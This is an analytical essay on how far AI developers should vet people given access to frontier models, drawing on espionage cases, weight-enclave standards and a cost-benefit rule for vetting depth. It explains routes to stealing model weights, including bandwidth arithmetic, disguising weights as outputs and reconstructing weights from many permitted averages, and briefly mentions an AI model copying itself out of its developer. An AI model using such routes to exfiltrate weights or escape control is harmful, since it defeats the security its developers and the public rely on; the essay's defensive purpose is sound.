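Trouble at work, such as demotion, refused leave or a revoked clearance, contributed to the decision to misuse access in 20 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied. Because vetting can lead to a revoked clearance, it can contribute to the misuse it is meant to prevent. If a developer suspends an engineer's access because of a mistaken record and doesn't explain why, the engineer has a new grievance and may still know a great deal about the model.

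### What a deeper or continuous check would have shown

Daniel Khalife, a British soldier, passed sensitive material to Iranian intelligence, including the names of special forces personnel. In February 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 years and three months in prison. He had gathered information over two and a half years, according to AFP's *Ex-UK soldier jailed for 14 years for spying for Iran* (2025).

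Khalife told police he had hoped to work in military intelligence or an elite signals unit, but that an officer had warned him he was unlikely to pass high-level vetting because his mother was born in Iran (Iran Times, 2025). If so, the prospect of refusal may have kept him out of more sensitive work, but he could still do serious harm from the post he had.

According to Iran Times, the judge said that the army had already vetted and cleared Khalife when he first contacted Iran. Even a deeper check could not have found a relationship that did not yet exist. The Jerusalem Post reports that she also said he had "the makings of an exemplary soldier" when he joined. A long interview might have revealed his taste for intrigue, since he testified that a television drama had inspired his scheme to become a double agent. Automated record checks would probably have found little, because he was paid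 in cash.

Police began investigating Khalife after he made anonymous calls to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, offering to work as a double agent. The New Arab's *Ex-British soldier who spied for Iran* reports that the security services had been unaware of his contacts.

Edward Snowden had worked for the CIA and several contractors before he gave journalists files from the National Security Agency in 2013. He later said he had taken his last contractor job to get access to more material. It is hard to decide whether to count him among people who meant harm when they joined, because he apparently had no such plan when he first received a clearance but had one when he changed employer. An employer that accepts an existing clearance may never ask why the person wants the new job. A financial check would also have done little to identify him, because he acted from conviction.

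Jack Teixeira, an American airman, posted secret documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, which a Top Secret investigation could have found by talking to people who knew him. Superiors later admonished him more than once over his interest in intelligence he did not need for his job, but he kept his access. Deeper vetting at the start might have helped, but the simplest remedy was to act on what his unit had already seen.

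Some checks work as intended. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph test in October 1995. The failure led to surveillance and a review of his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. The CIA treated the failed test as a reason to investigate further, which is how the National Research Council later recommended using polygraph results. But Nicholson had already been selling secrets for 16 months when he took the test, and he betrayed every CIA trainee he had worked with.

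A repeat check also has to come soon enough to catch the offender. Jaros and colleagues could establish how long the offending lasted in 79 of their cases, and in 32 of those it lasted two years or less. Offending that brief could start and end between two of the old American reinvestigations. Continuous vetting helps only if the offender leaves a trace in some record.

Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, left little for vetting to detect. In 2011 he met a Chinese graduate student and began an affair with her. He gave her classified information, and on his foreign contact declarations he changed her name to a masculine form. He also asked his wife for a divorce. Continuous vetting might have found the divorce, but thousands of cleared people divorce every year, so it would have done little to distinguish him from them.

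### What colleagues notice

Other people often notice warning signs before an arrest. In 32 of the 83 cases in the study by Jaros and colleagues, someone had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Twenty-one offenders had told a friend, colleague, relative or online acquaintance what they were doing. Before US Navy sailor Jinchao Wei sold anything, he told a shipmate that he thought a contact was asking him to commit espionage, according to Court Watch.

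These figures give some support for training staff to recognise and report warning signs. They do not show how many false reports such training would produce, because the study has no comparison group of loyal employees, many of whom also quarrel with their managers or become withdrawn. The signs are also clearer in hindsight, since a colleague may remember an odd remark only after an arrest.

### Theft at Google

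In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential AI material to benefit China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10 (Axios, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*, 2026).

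Ding at first did his job as expected, according to Information Age. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied the material to his personal Google Cloud account. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, two weeks before he resigned. Like most of the people in the PERSEREC studies, he seems to have become disloyal after he was hired, so an investigation at hiring might have found nothing.

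By 2023, vetting could have found more, because Ding was looking for investors in China and advertising Google's technology there. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, though not quite as blatant. A continuous check of American arrests and debts would have missed Ding's activities in China. A yearly question about outside business might have helped. Ding could have lied, but a search of Chinese business news or investor events might have caught the lie. Google's own records of what he copied would have provided earlier and more direct evidence.

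Ding is a Chinese citizen, so a ban based on nationality would have stopped him, but a company cannot tell from one conviction how many of its other Chinese engineers, if any, would do the same.

### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The company planned to let a limited number of companies test it. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They kept using it regularly, though apparently not for cybersecurity.

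SiliconANGLE (2026) says the group got in using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) describes the contractor's access as only part of the explanation. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and said it had no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

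It is unclear what checks the contractor's employee had passed. But if the accounts are right, vetting would have covered at most one member of the group, and the others could use the model without anyone checking who they were. A search for debts or foreign ties might also have found nothing, since people who share access with friends out of curiosity may have neither.

In a similar case from 1985, Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a company that transcribed secret congressional testimony, took home classified pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviets. He had no clearance, had earlier lost an FBI job that required one, and had spent several years in drug rehabilitation. The company had lied to government auditors about its security. The warning signs were easy to find, and even a light check would have helped if the company had kept people who failed it away from the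 papers.

### What vetting prevents without a record

Defenders of vetting can reply that studies of spies cover only the cases where vetting failed. Someone with a false degree and two undisclosed criminal convictions may see the questionnaire and apply elsewhere, and so never appear in a PERSEREC report. Heuer also considers the fear of being caught one of the main reasons why people with access to secrets so rarely betray them.

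The National Research Council accepted a version of this argument even for the polygraph. Based on field reports and indirect evidence, it thought the test probably deterred some security violations and some unsuitable applicants, and led other people to confess. It attributed these effects to people's belief in the test, which can be strong even if the test is inaccurate. This gives organisations a reason to exaggerate how well their checks work.

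Vetting may also deter honest people who fear a mistake or dislike questions about their relationships, and the council warned that agencies could lose skilled staff in this way. A developer could count how many candidates withdraw after seeing its vetting form, but it could not tell which of them had been planning a theft. Managers may also come to trust the check too much and neglect other precautions.

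Vetting is also only one layer of protection, so it does not have to catch everyone. If 10 people each make one attempt to steal a model and technical controls stop 90% of attempts, one succeeds on average. If vetting first keeps out half of them, the average falls to 0.5. Vetting helps less if the people who deceive the vetting officers are also the best at getting round the controls.

Jaros and colleagues regard a thorough background investigation as only the start of a security programme. Their first recommendation was for physical controls, with fewer places to print sensitive files and random searches at the exit, because thieves had most often carried material out of the door, usually in an everyday bag such as a briefcase or gym bag.

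## Supervision and technical limits as substitutes for deeper vetting

Exit searches can catch a thief who passed vetting. UK government guidance goes further and lets departments accept less vetting when someone supervises the work. A person with only BPSS, the basic employment check, may in exceptional cases use SECRET material under supervision if their security team authorises it in writing. A person with SC may occasionally use TOP SECRET material under supervision. Both exceptions allow access one classification above what the person's vetting would normally permit.

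Departments also ask for more vetting where supervision is limited. They may require the Enhanced Security Check for overseas posts where managers see less of the post holder than usual. Under the American points system for grading posts, closer supervision similarly moved the server engineer's post at the federal laboratory from moderate to low risk.

The British system accepts supervision in place of deeper vetting only when access is rare. A department could not have BPSS holders read SECRET files every day, even under supervision. An AI developer may be able to use supervision this way for daily work, because software can do much of the supervising.

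### Keeping the model on the developer's machines

The simplest technical limit is to let Ruth Hallam use the model without sending it to her. Bucknall and Trager propose "research APIs", interfaces that give each researcher the least access their project needs. Hallam would send her questions and name the layers she wanted to study, and the developer's machines would run the model and return only those layers' activations. Fine-tuning would work the same way. The developer could log and limit her requests.

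Hosted access prevents the worst outcome, a stolen copy of the model, so vetting has fewer risks to address. Vetting is still necessary because a person can weaken a model's safeguards through hosted fine-tuning. Bucknall and Trager would reserve the extra features for sufficiently trusted researchers with relevant projects.

Developers can prevent some leaks by hosting a model instead of handing out copies. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, reports that the French company Mistral gave a full model to a few business partners, and that an employee of one of them apparently leaked it in January 2024. Meta planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers, but it appeared on the forum 4chan a week after the company announced it. Mistral could hardly have vetted every employee of every partner, but with hosted access that employee would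 have had no file to leak.

Volkov and his co-authors doubt that auditors can do good work with queries alone, so they suggest two ways to give auditors more access. One is a locked-down laptop that connects to the developer's research system and has no USB ports, printer or external display. Hallam could use it to work with the model's internals from her university, though she could still photograph the screen. The other is a secure reading room, where she would hand in her phone at the door and could not take paper or drives in or out.

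Hosted access also depends on the developer noticing misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models for purposes outside their work. This may be the April 2026 breach of Mythos Preview that Bloomberg reported. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. But the contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

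### How long it takes to copy a model

A model's size offers some protection because a larger file takes longer to send. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte (eight bits), takes up about 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

A thief with the fast connection could finish copying the weights overnight. With the slow one, the theft would take three months, giving the developer time to notice, and a thief who used only a tenth of the connection's capacity to avoid attention would need two and a half years. The limit on speed works even if vetting has failed, because it applies to all staff, honest or not. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that the company has put preliminary limits of this kind on the systems that hold its weights.

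The limit does far less to protect anything small:

| What leaves | Approximate size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Hallam's raw activations for 5,000 answers | 3 terabytes | 6.7 hours | 278 days |
| The text of those answers | 6 megabytes | 0.05 seconds | 48 seconds |
| A training method described in 2,000 characters | 2 kilobytes | Almost instant | 0.016 seconds |

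A bandwidth limit is a reasonable substitute for some of the vetting of people who handle model weights, but not for the vetting of people who know how the developer trains its models. Those people could send out a training method in a fraction of a second, or simply remember it.

The limit also stops Hallam from sending out her raw recording, which is larger than the model. She would have to analyse the activations on the developer's machines and take away only the results. One score for each of 100 layers on each of 5,000 questions would make 500,000 numbers. At two bytes each, they would total one megabyte, which would take eight seconds to send at the slower speed.

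A developer has to set the bandwidth limit for each model. The hypothetical model described earlier, with 120 billion weights at two bytes each, would take only 22 days to steal at 1 megabit a second. Compressing the weights would shorten the time. A thief could also disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could help expose the disguised weights.

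None of this stops a person from carrying the file out on a one-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket, so the developer also has to control who can reach the machines.

### Escorts and two-person rules

An escort accompanies somebody who lacks the vetting for a place or system. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, publishes the current US government rules for escorting maintenance staff. Under these rules, an escort must be fully cleared, have authorised access and be "technically qualified".

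Microsoft's experience shows why the last condition matters. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the company had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department computer systems. The department required people with access to its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances act as "digital escorts". An engineer in China joined a video call and sent commands to the escort, who pasted them into the government's system.

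The escorts had passed vetting, but many could not understand what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as a bonus. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the arrangement told ProPublica that escorts would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

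Microsoft said that escorts received training and that a separate internal process reviewed requests. A former vice-president also pointed to its activity logs and called the remaining risk minimal. The case shows a weak control, but ProPublica did not establish that any engineer had attacked the system. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work soon after the report. In September 2025, ProPublica reported that the Defense Department had banned the practice and now required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they oversee. Logs must identify the escort and the engineer and record the commands.

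An AI developer would find it hard to spare qualified escorts. An escort would need to understand interpretability research to judge whether Hallam's program was measuring activations or copying model weights into its results. The developer probably has few such people and wants them to do their own research.

A two-person rule requires two people to approve an action. Anthropic uses one for access to its model weights. If one engineer in 1,000 would help steal a model and the developer pairs engineers at random, the chance that both members of a pair would help is one in a million. That is far lower than any background check is likely to achieve.

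That figure holds only if each engineer examines what the other proposes. If a busy colleague approves half of all requests without reading them, a dishonest engineer will succeed about half the time. Two friends may also be more likely to agree to a theft than two strangers, so the US government's security guidance suggests rotating the pairs.

### Weight enclaves

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, combines most of these controls. It requires "weight enclaves" inside the company's protected network, which has no connection to the outside world. The enclaves hold the models the company has decided need this protection. Any system that works directly on those models' weights must also be in an enclave, including systems for fine-tuning and interpretability research.

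Only approved programs can run in an enclave. Someone must test and cryptographically sign each program, and the chips check the signature before running it. The standard bars interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and types another. People can still try unreviewed code elsewhere on the company's network, in confined environments that cannot reach the weights.

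Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on a speed, and they note that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. To stay under the limit, a company could combine results inside the enclave or remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer. Larger transfers must use encrypted drives.

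The enclaves are inside the red zones, where only people at SenL-5 may go unescorted. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a phone or other wireless device. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. When an operation on the weights needs two approvals, one must come from a SenL-5 custodian.

Thiergart and colleagues justify the two-person rule partly by pointing to the limits of private vetting against sophisticated attackers. They use supervision to compensate for vetting that may have failed, but still require the deepest private vetting for anyone who works unescorted in a red zone. A developer facing less capable attackers might reasonably rely on the same controls and vet fewer people that deeply.

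Current AI chips cannot yet prevent a person from combining several permitted operations to steal a model's weights. For instance, an approved program might return the average of 1,000 weights. One average reveals very little, but somebody who collected 1,000 suitably different averages could work out every weight in the group. The bandwidth limit would slow this down, since recovering the whole model would still require extracting a huge quantity of numbers.

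### What an enclave leaves for an outside researcher

Hallam could not log in from her university because the protected network has no outside connection, but the developer could run her program for her. She would write it there and test it on a small public model. The developer's staff would then check it, sign it and run it in the enclave, and somebody would review the results before sending them to her. She would never have direct access to the weights, so she might need little more than an identity check and a contract.

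This would suit a fixed test much better than exploratory research. Suppose Hallam needs 20 versions of her program because each result suggests what to try next. She might finish in an afternoon with interactive access, but she would need 40 working days if each version took two working days to check. She could also miss things, since a researcher often notices a strange pattern only while looking at data she did not plan to collect.

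Hallam might instead visit a red zone under escort. A SenL-5 employee would have to stay with her continuously, and the two-person rule would require another authorised person in the area. A 40-hour week of her research could therefore take up 80 hours of staff time. If the developer had only 20 people at SenL-5, that would be a tenth of their combined working hours, unless they could do other work while they watched her. She might also overhear how the company trains its models, which an escort could not undo.

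These restrictions apply only to the models a company places in its enclaves. If an older model gave the same kind of wrong answer, Hallam could study that model through an ordinary hosted interface. This would not help if only the strongest model showed the behaviour, which may be the case in research on whether models recognise tests.

The enclave is still more open to her than RAND's scheme, which bars outsiders from the weights at SL4 and above, no matter how thoroughly a government has vetted them. Volkov and his co-authors also see secure rooms as a way to widen access, and suggest placing them in universities and cities where many AI researchers work. A shared room near Hallam would save her a journey, but it would need someone to run it.

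### The people who run the controls

Supervision moves the need for trust onto the people who approve programs, hold the signing keys, set the bandwidth limit and read the logs. An administrator who can raise the limit from 1 megabit to 1 gigabit a second can cut three months of copying to an afternoon. The person who signs programs can approve one that steals the weights. These people need the deepest vetting a developer can arrange, even if they never do any research.

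Supervision and technical limits can still greatly reduce the number of people who need deeper vetting. If 20 operators run the controls for 200 researchers, the developer can concentrate its interviews and financial reviews on the 20. The developer would then depend heavily on those operators, and an intelligence service would know whom to approach.

Operators also have to put the safeguards in place. After Edward Snowden took files from the National Security Agency, the agency began 40 measures to protect its systems from insiders. By June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven of the measures that seemed most important. It reported in August 2016 that the agency had carried out two effectively and two in part, and had not effectively carried out the other three.

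The partly completed measures included a two-person rule for data centres and machine rooms. Auditors found unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited. The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people with special access to its systems, and could not fully monitor what those people did. Government Executive (2017), reporting on the redacted audit, says the agency lacked a strategy and a detailed plan for the work. The audit is ten years old, and the agency may have since fixed these faults. Even so, an agency with a very large security budget and a recent disaster to learn from struggled to run the kind of controls that AI developers are now adopting.

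Developers are still building their physical defences. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added new goals for the physical security of its data centres, as it builds more of its own. A developer that reduced its vetting because it planned strong controls would be exposed until those controls worked.

Close supervision also slows research. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argues that the strict separation of information typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thinks American clearances take too long for the industry, so she favours adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones elsewhere. Volkov and his co-authors ask whether working in a secure room would slow an auditor by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten, and leave the question open.

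Supervision takes more work the longer a project lasts, while most of the work of vetting comes at the start. If supervision added 20% to the time Hallam needed, a project of 10 working days would take 12, and she could start without waiting months for an investigation. A three-year project of 660 working days would take 132 days longer. The developer would have more reason to vet her deeply for the longer project, if vetting allowed it to relax the supervision.

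## Whether vetting depth matched to access depth is proportionate

A developer could vet Ruth Hallam more deeply for a three-year project than for a two-week one, and more deeply for weights than for activations. Each extra check is proportionate only if it serves its purpose, does what no lighter measure would do as well, and costs less than the harm it prevents. The argument for matching vetting depth to access depth therefore needs four premises:

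1. The deeper a person's access, the more harm they could do.
2. Deeper vetting stops more of the people who would do that harm.
3. No lighter measure would stop them as well.
4. The harm prevented is greater than the burden of the extra vetting.

If one of these is false for a particular kind of access, the developer has no good reason to deepen the check for it.

### Testing the premises

Harm rises with access as long as the model stays the same and the deeper access includes everything the shallower access allows. A copy of the weights allows everything that ordinary queries do, but activation access doesn't include the ability to fine-tune a hosted model. The pattern also depends on the kind of harm, since IST's working groups expected the risk of reinforcing social bias to go up and down as access increased.

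Kembery and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most work on model access relied on theoretical risks and benefits because data was scarce. They wanted evaluators to run the same tests of harmful abilities under each kind of access, which would show how much each kind adds to those abilities. Without such tests, a developer has to rank the middle levels of access by judgement. The premise that deeper access is more dangerous fails when the models differ, since text access to a dangerous unreleased model can do more harm than the weights of a weak one. Vetting is easier to defend as proportionate if it is matched to the damage a person could do with the access, which British and American officials already grade.

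Deeper vetting probably stops some more people, though nobody knows how many. Most known offenders seem to have turned to misuse only after they were hired, so the case for repeated checks and attentive colleagues is at least as strong as the case for a longer initial interview.

Lighter measures often work just as well for outside researchers. If Hallam reads activations through a hosted tool, a review of her finances would add very little. Technical limits also protect against an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company, which vetting people cannot address. Thiergart and colleagues count this as a distinct kind of insider threat, and expect many of the defences against foreign states to work against it too.

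No lighter measure works as well as deeper vetting for the people who run those defences, or for researchers who know how the developer trains its models. Whether deeper vetting is worth its burden, for them or for anyone else, depends partly on a calculation.

### A rule for moving up one level

A developer should move a position up one vetting level if

p × Δd × H × (1 − s) > C + L

The left side is the harm that the extra vetting prevents, averaged over everyone who undergoes it:

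- p is the chance that a person who has passed the present level would misuse the access.
- Δd is the share of those people whom the next level would stop, whether by refusing them, deterring them or catching them in time.
- H is the harm that one successful misuse would do.
- s is the share of attempts that other controls would stop anyway.

On the right, C is the extra cost per person of the deeper check, and L is the loss from honest people wrongly refused because of it, averaged over everyone.

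The figures in this example are invented. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, Δd is 0.2 and H is $1 billion. Without other controls, the deeper check would prevent an average of 0.0001 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $20,000 of harm per person. That falls to $10,000 if other controls stop half of attempts, and to $2,000 if they stop 90%.

Suppose also that the deeper check costs an extra $5,400 per applicant, close to the difference in price between an American Tier 3 and Tier 5 investigation, and wrongly refuses one more honest applicant in every 100. If each of those refusals costs the developer $160,000 in recruitment and lost work, that adds $1,600 per applicant, for a total of $7,000. The deeper check is then worthwhile with the weaker controls but not with the stronger ones, and it breaks even when other controls stop 65% of attempts.

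The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. With the stronger controls, the gain is $200 per person if p is 1 in 100,000 and $20,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. A developer therefore cannot use the rule to calculate an exact vetting budget, but can still use it to compare positions, because a tenfold difference in possible harm matters whatever the value of p.

Cheap checks pass the test easily. DCSA sells a credit check as a $12 extra. If it led to almost no wrongful refusals, it would need to stop only about one misuser in 800 to pay for itself, even where other controls stop 90% of attempts. The decision is much harder for interviews and full financial reviews.

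Delay could be the largest cost. In the spring of 2026, American investigations took an average of 25 days longer (about 18 working days) for high-risk posts than for moderate-risk ones. If an engineer's work is worth $1,000 a day and the engineer can do nothing useful while waiting, the delay adds $18,000 and the burden rises to $25,000. The deeper check would then be disproportionate in both examples. A developer can avoid most of this cost by giving new staff other work while they wait, or by starting the check before they need access.

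The developer should also compare deeper vetting with spending the same money on controls. If controls currently stop half of all attempts, raising that share to 60% would prevent an average of $10,000 of harm per person, the same as deeper vetting. The developer should improve the controls first if doing so costs less than the $7,000 per person that deeper vetting costs. Deeper vetting would then prevent $8,000 of harm per person, so it would still be worth its cost. If the controls stopped 70% of attempts, deeper vetting would prevent only $6,000 of harm per person and would no longer be worth its cost.

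Most of the harm from a stolen model may also fall on people outside the company. If the developer would suffer only $200 million of the $1 billion, deeper vetting under the weaker controls is worth $2,000 per person to the developer but $10,000 to society. A developer acting in its own interest would not pay for it. This gives governments a reason to require the deepest checks for some positions, or to help pay for them. Developers also have too little incentive to avoid wrongful refusals, because a refused engineer may lose a career while the developer loses only a candidate.

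### How far open-weight models trail

H should count only the harm that a person could not already do with a model that anyone can download. It therefore depends heavily on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the lag was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task.

By December 2026, the general gap between open-weight and closed models was about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched the leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the first closed model to match it was Claude Fable 5.1, from 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177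 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

The gap is wider in some areas. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used another Epoch AI index to rank models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 ranked highest among open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained some open-weight models on the public questions, in which case the private tests are the better guide.

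The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own cyberattack tests, some of which measure how far a model can get through a simulated company network without help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), the open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one.

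Mythos 5 is one of the two models covered by the US government's June order. Less than five months later, on 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on these tests. Anybody in the world could then download it without being vetted. Open-weight models can already do harm. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

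One objection to vetting is that a developer gains nothing by vetting people before giving them abilities that open-weight models already offer everyone. The objection is sound when an equally capable open-weight model exists. When the closed model is still ahead, vetting can restrict access only to the abilities that open-weight models lack, so the benefit of vetting should be counted only for the months until they catch up.

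Suppose, again with invented figures, that a stolen model would allow $250 million of harm a month until then. H is $750 million for a three-month lead and $1.75 billion for a seven-month lead. If controls stop half of all attempts and the other figures are unchanged, deeper vetting is worth $7,500 per person with the shorter lead and $17,500 with the longer one, both more than the burden of $7,000. If controls stop 90% of attempts, it is worth $1,500 and $3,500, both less than the burden.

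A lead of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Raschka's figures also cover only models the public can use, and a developer's strongest internal model may be much further ahead.

### Four people and their levels

The rule gives very different results for four possible applicants. The figures below are invented, with p kept at 1 in 10,000 and three vetting levels: a basic check, a middle level that adds financial records and a review of foreign ties, and a top level that adds interviews. The step to the middle level stops 10% of misusers for a burden of $1,000, and the step from there to the top level stops another 20% for $7,000.

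| Person | Extra harm possible (H) | Stopped by other controls (s) | Gain from the middle level | Gain from the top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student reading a released model's activations through a hosted tool | $1 million | 90% | $1 | $2 |
| Evaluator fine-tuning an unreleased model with its safeguards off | $500 million | 50% | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Engineer who can copy the strongest internal model | $1 billion | 50% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
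| Academic who wants weights when an equal open-weight model exists | $10 million | 0% | $100 | $200 |

One of Hallam's students might learn a little about the model's design, which could interest a competitor. The nearest government levels are BPSS in Britain and Tier 1 in the United States, and both cover more than the developer needs. BPSS checks the right to work in the UK, which a student in Brazil has no reason to have, and recent employment, though a 20-year-old may never have had a job. Tier 1 costs $197, about a hundred times the gain from the top level in the table. The developer should confirm the student's identity and university so that it knows whose account to close if something goes wrong, but the rest of either check would add almost nothing.

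Middle-level vetting is proportionate for the evaluator, but top-level vetting is not. She never holds the model's weights, but she could use the model to get immediate help with a cyberattack. The closest equivalents to the middle level are Security Check (SC) clearance in Britain and Tier 3 investigations in the United States, which both cover foreign ties and finances, usually without an interview.

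Security Check (SC) clearance is an imperfect fit for an evaluator testing a model before its release, because it is meant for long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access. Such a test might last only two weeks, less than the 25 days UK Security Vetting aims to take for an SC, so the developer or a government institute would have to vet a pool of evaluators in advance. The UK government sets a partial precedent by allowing SC for people who could not make reasonable progress in their careers without it, even if their current post does not need it.

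SC also has little to do with how outsiders got into Mythos Preview, apparently through a contractor's credentials. The Enhanced Security Check might suit some evaluators better because it includes an interview and an internet questionnaire. But it would cost more, and separate login keys that work only on the evaluator's own machine would address the credential problem more directly.

In the United States, the evaluator's vetting level could depend on how closely she is supervised. According to DCSA's *Case Types & Forms*, a noncritical-sensitive post needs a Tier 3 investigation if its public trust risk is moderate, but Tier 5 if the risk is high. If working unobserved makes the risk high, she could need a far more expensive check than if somebody reviewed her requests. This is sensible in principle, but the developer could avoid the expense by reviewing them.

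Vetting passes both steps for the engineer who can copy the strongest internal model. The nearest levels are DV, which Britain already uses for the most sensitive nuclear material, and Tier 5, which the Department of Energy requires for its Q clearance. Both levels can apply to work that involves no classified papers.

The government levels still fit the engineer badly. Neither government would normally vet a private engineer who does no government work, and American clearances are largely closed to foreign citizens. Full DV checks are seven years apart, which is a long time at a company whose models change every few months. A private version would need yearly questions about finances and outside business, supplemented by the developer's own logs. Even then, the top level would be much weaker without government records, so the 20% in the table may be too optimistic for a developer working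 alone.

Hallam, the academic, might ask for the weights of a closed model that is no better than one she can download. Having the weights is the deepest access anyone can have, but neither step up from the basic check is proportionate here, because the copy would let her or a thief do little that the open-weight model does not already allow. The nearest government levels are BPSS and Tier 1. A checklist based only on access depth would place her at DV or Tier 5, alongside the engineer.

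BPSS and Tier 1 don't cover the remaining risks, such as a theft from Hallam's university or an attack on the model's successor. A security review of the university, a contract and tampering tests would address these better than questions about her life.

The developer should also ask why Hallam needs this particular model. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by its own staff, requires access to weights, and that open-weight models make such research possible. Hallam can use the open-weight model without anyone's permission if she wants to study how models store facts in general. Her reason for access is much stronger if she is studying a fault that occurs only in the closed model.

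"Equal" also has to mean equal in the dangerous ability in question, because two models with the same general score may differ a great deal in what they can do with biology or computer networks. Open-weight models also vary greatly in size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on one popular website were about 400 times as large as others. The existence of a good open-weight model somewhere does not prove that the one Hallam could download is equal to the one she wants.

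If no equal open-weight model existed and the possible harm were $1 billion, vetting Hallam at the top level would be worth $20,000, twice as much as for the engineer. That would be enough to justify the deepest check under the developer's test. But the developer would do better to let her use the weights in place.

### Grading by access, capability and supervision

A developer that grades people by access alone needs only a short list, which might put hosted activations and fine-tuning in the middle level and copies of the weights in the top one. The student would then need the same check as the evaluator, and Hallam would need the same check as the engineer. For 100 academics in Hallam's position, the step to the top level would impose a burden of $700,000 and prevent an average of $20,000 of harm.

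The alternative is to grade each position by what the person can do with the model, how far the model is ahead of open-weight ones, and how closely the work is supervised. This is nearer to government practice, which already considers both potential damage and supervision.

One possible matching looks like this, with the British level first and the new American tier second:

| What the person can do | Model no stronger than open-weight ones | Stronger model, close supervision | Stronger model, little supervision |
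|---|---|---|---|
| Read or change activations through a hosted tool | Identity only | Identity only | BPSS / Low |
| Fine-tune a hosted model, or use it with safeguards off | Identity only | BPSS / Low | SC / Moderate |
| Copy the weights, or run the controls that protect them | BPSS / Low | SC / Moderate | DV / High |

The table uses the new American tiers because they put public trust and national security posts on one scale. It leaves out CTC, which is mainly a check against terrorism.

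"Close supervision" has to mean controls that already work, not planned ones. In practice, nobody closely supervises the most senior operators, so they would usually belong in the last column. Khawam and Schnabel recommend logging prompts and answers as well as file access for people who test models for dangerous abilities, because the model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file.

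Grading by access, supervision and model strength requires more judgement than grading by access alone, and a developer can abuse that judgement. A manager who wants to hire someone quickly could overstate how closely the person will be supervised or understate how strong the model is. Access is much easier to verify, since an auditor can check the system's permissions to see who can copy the weights. The developer could reduce the problem by having someone outside the research team set the grades, and by treating any model as stronger than open-weight ones until tests show otherwise.

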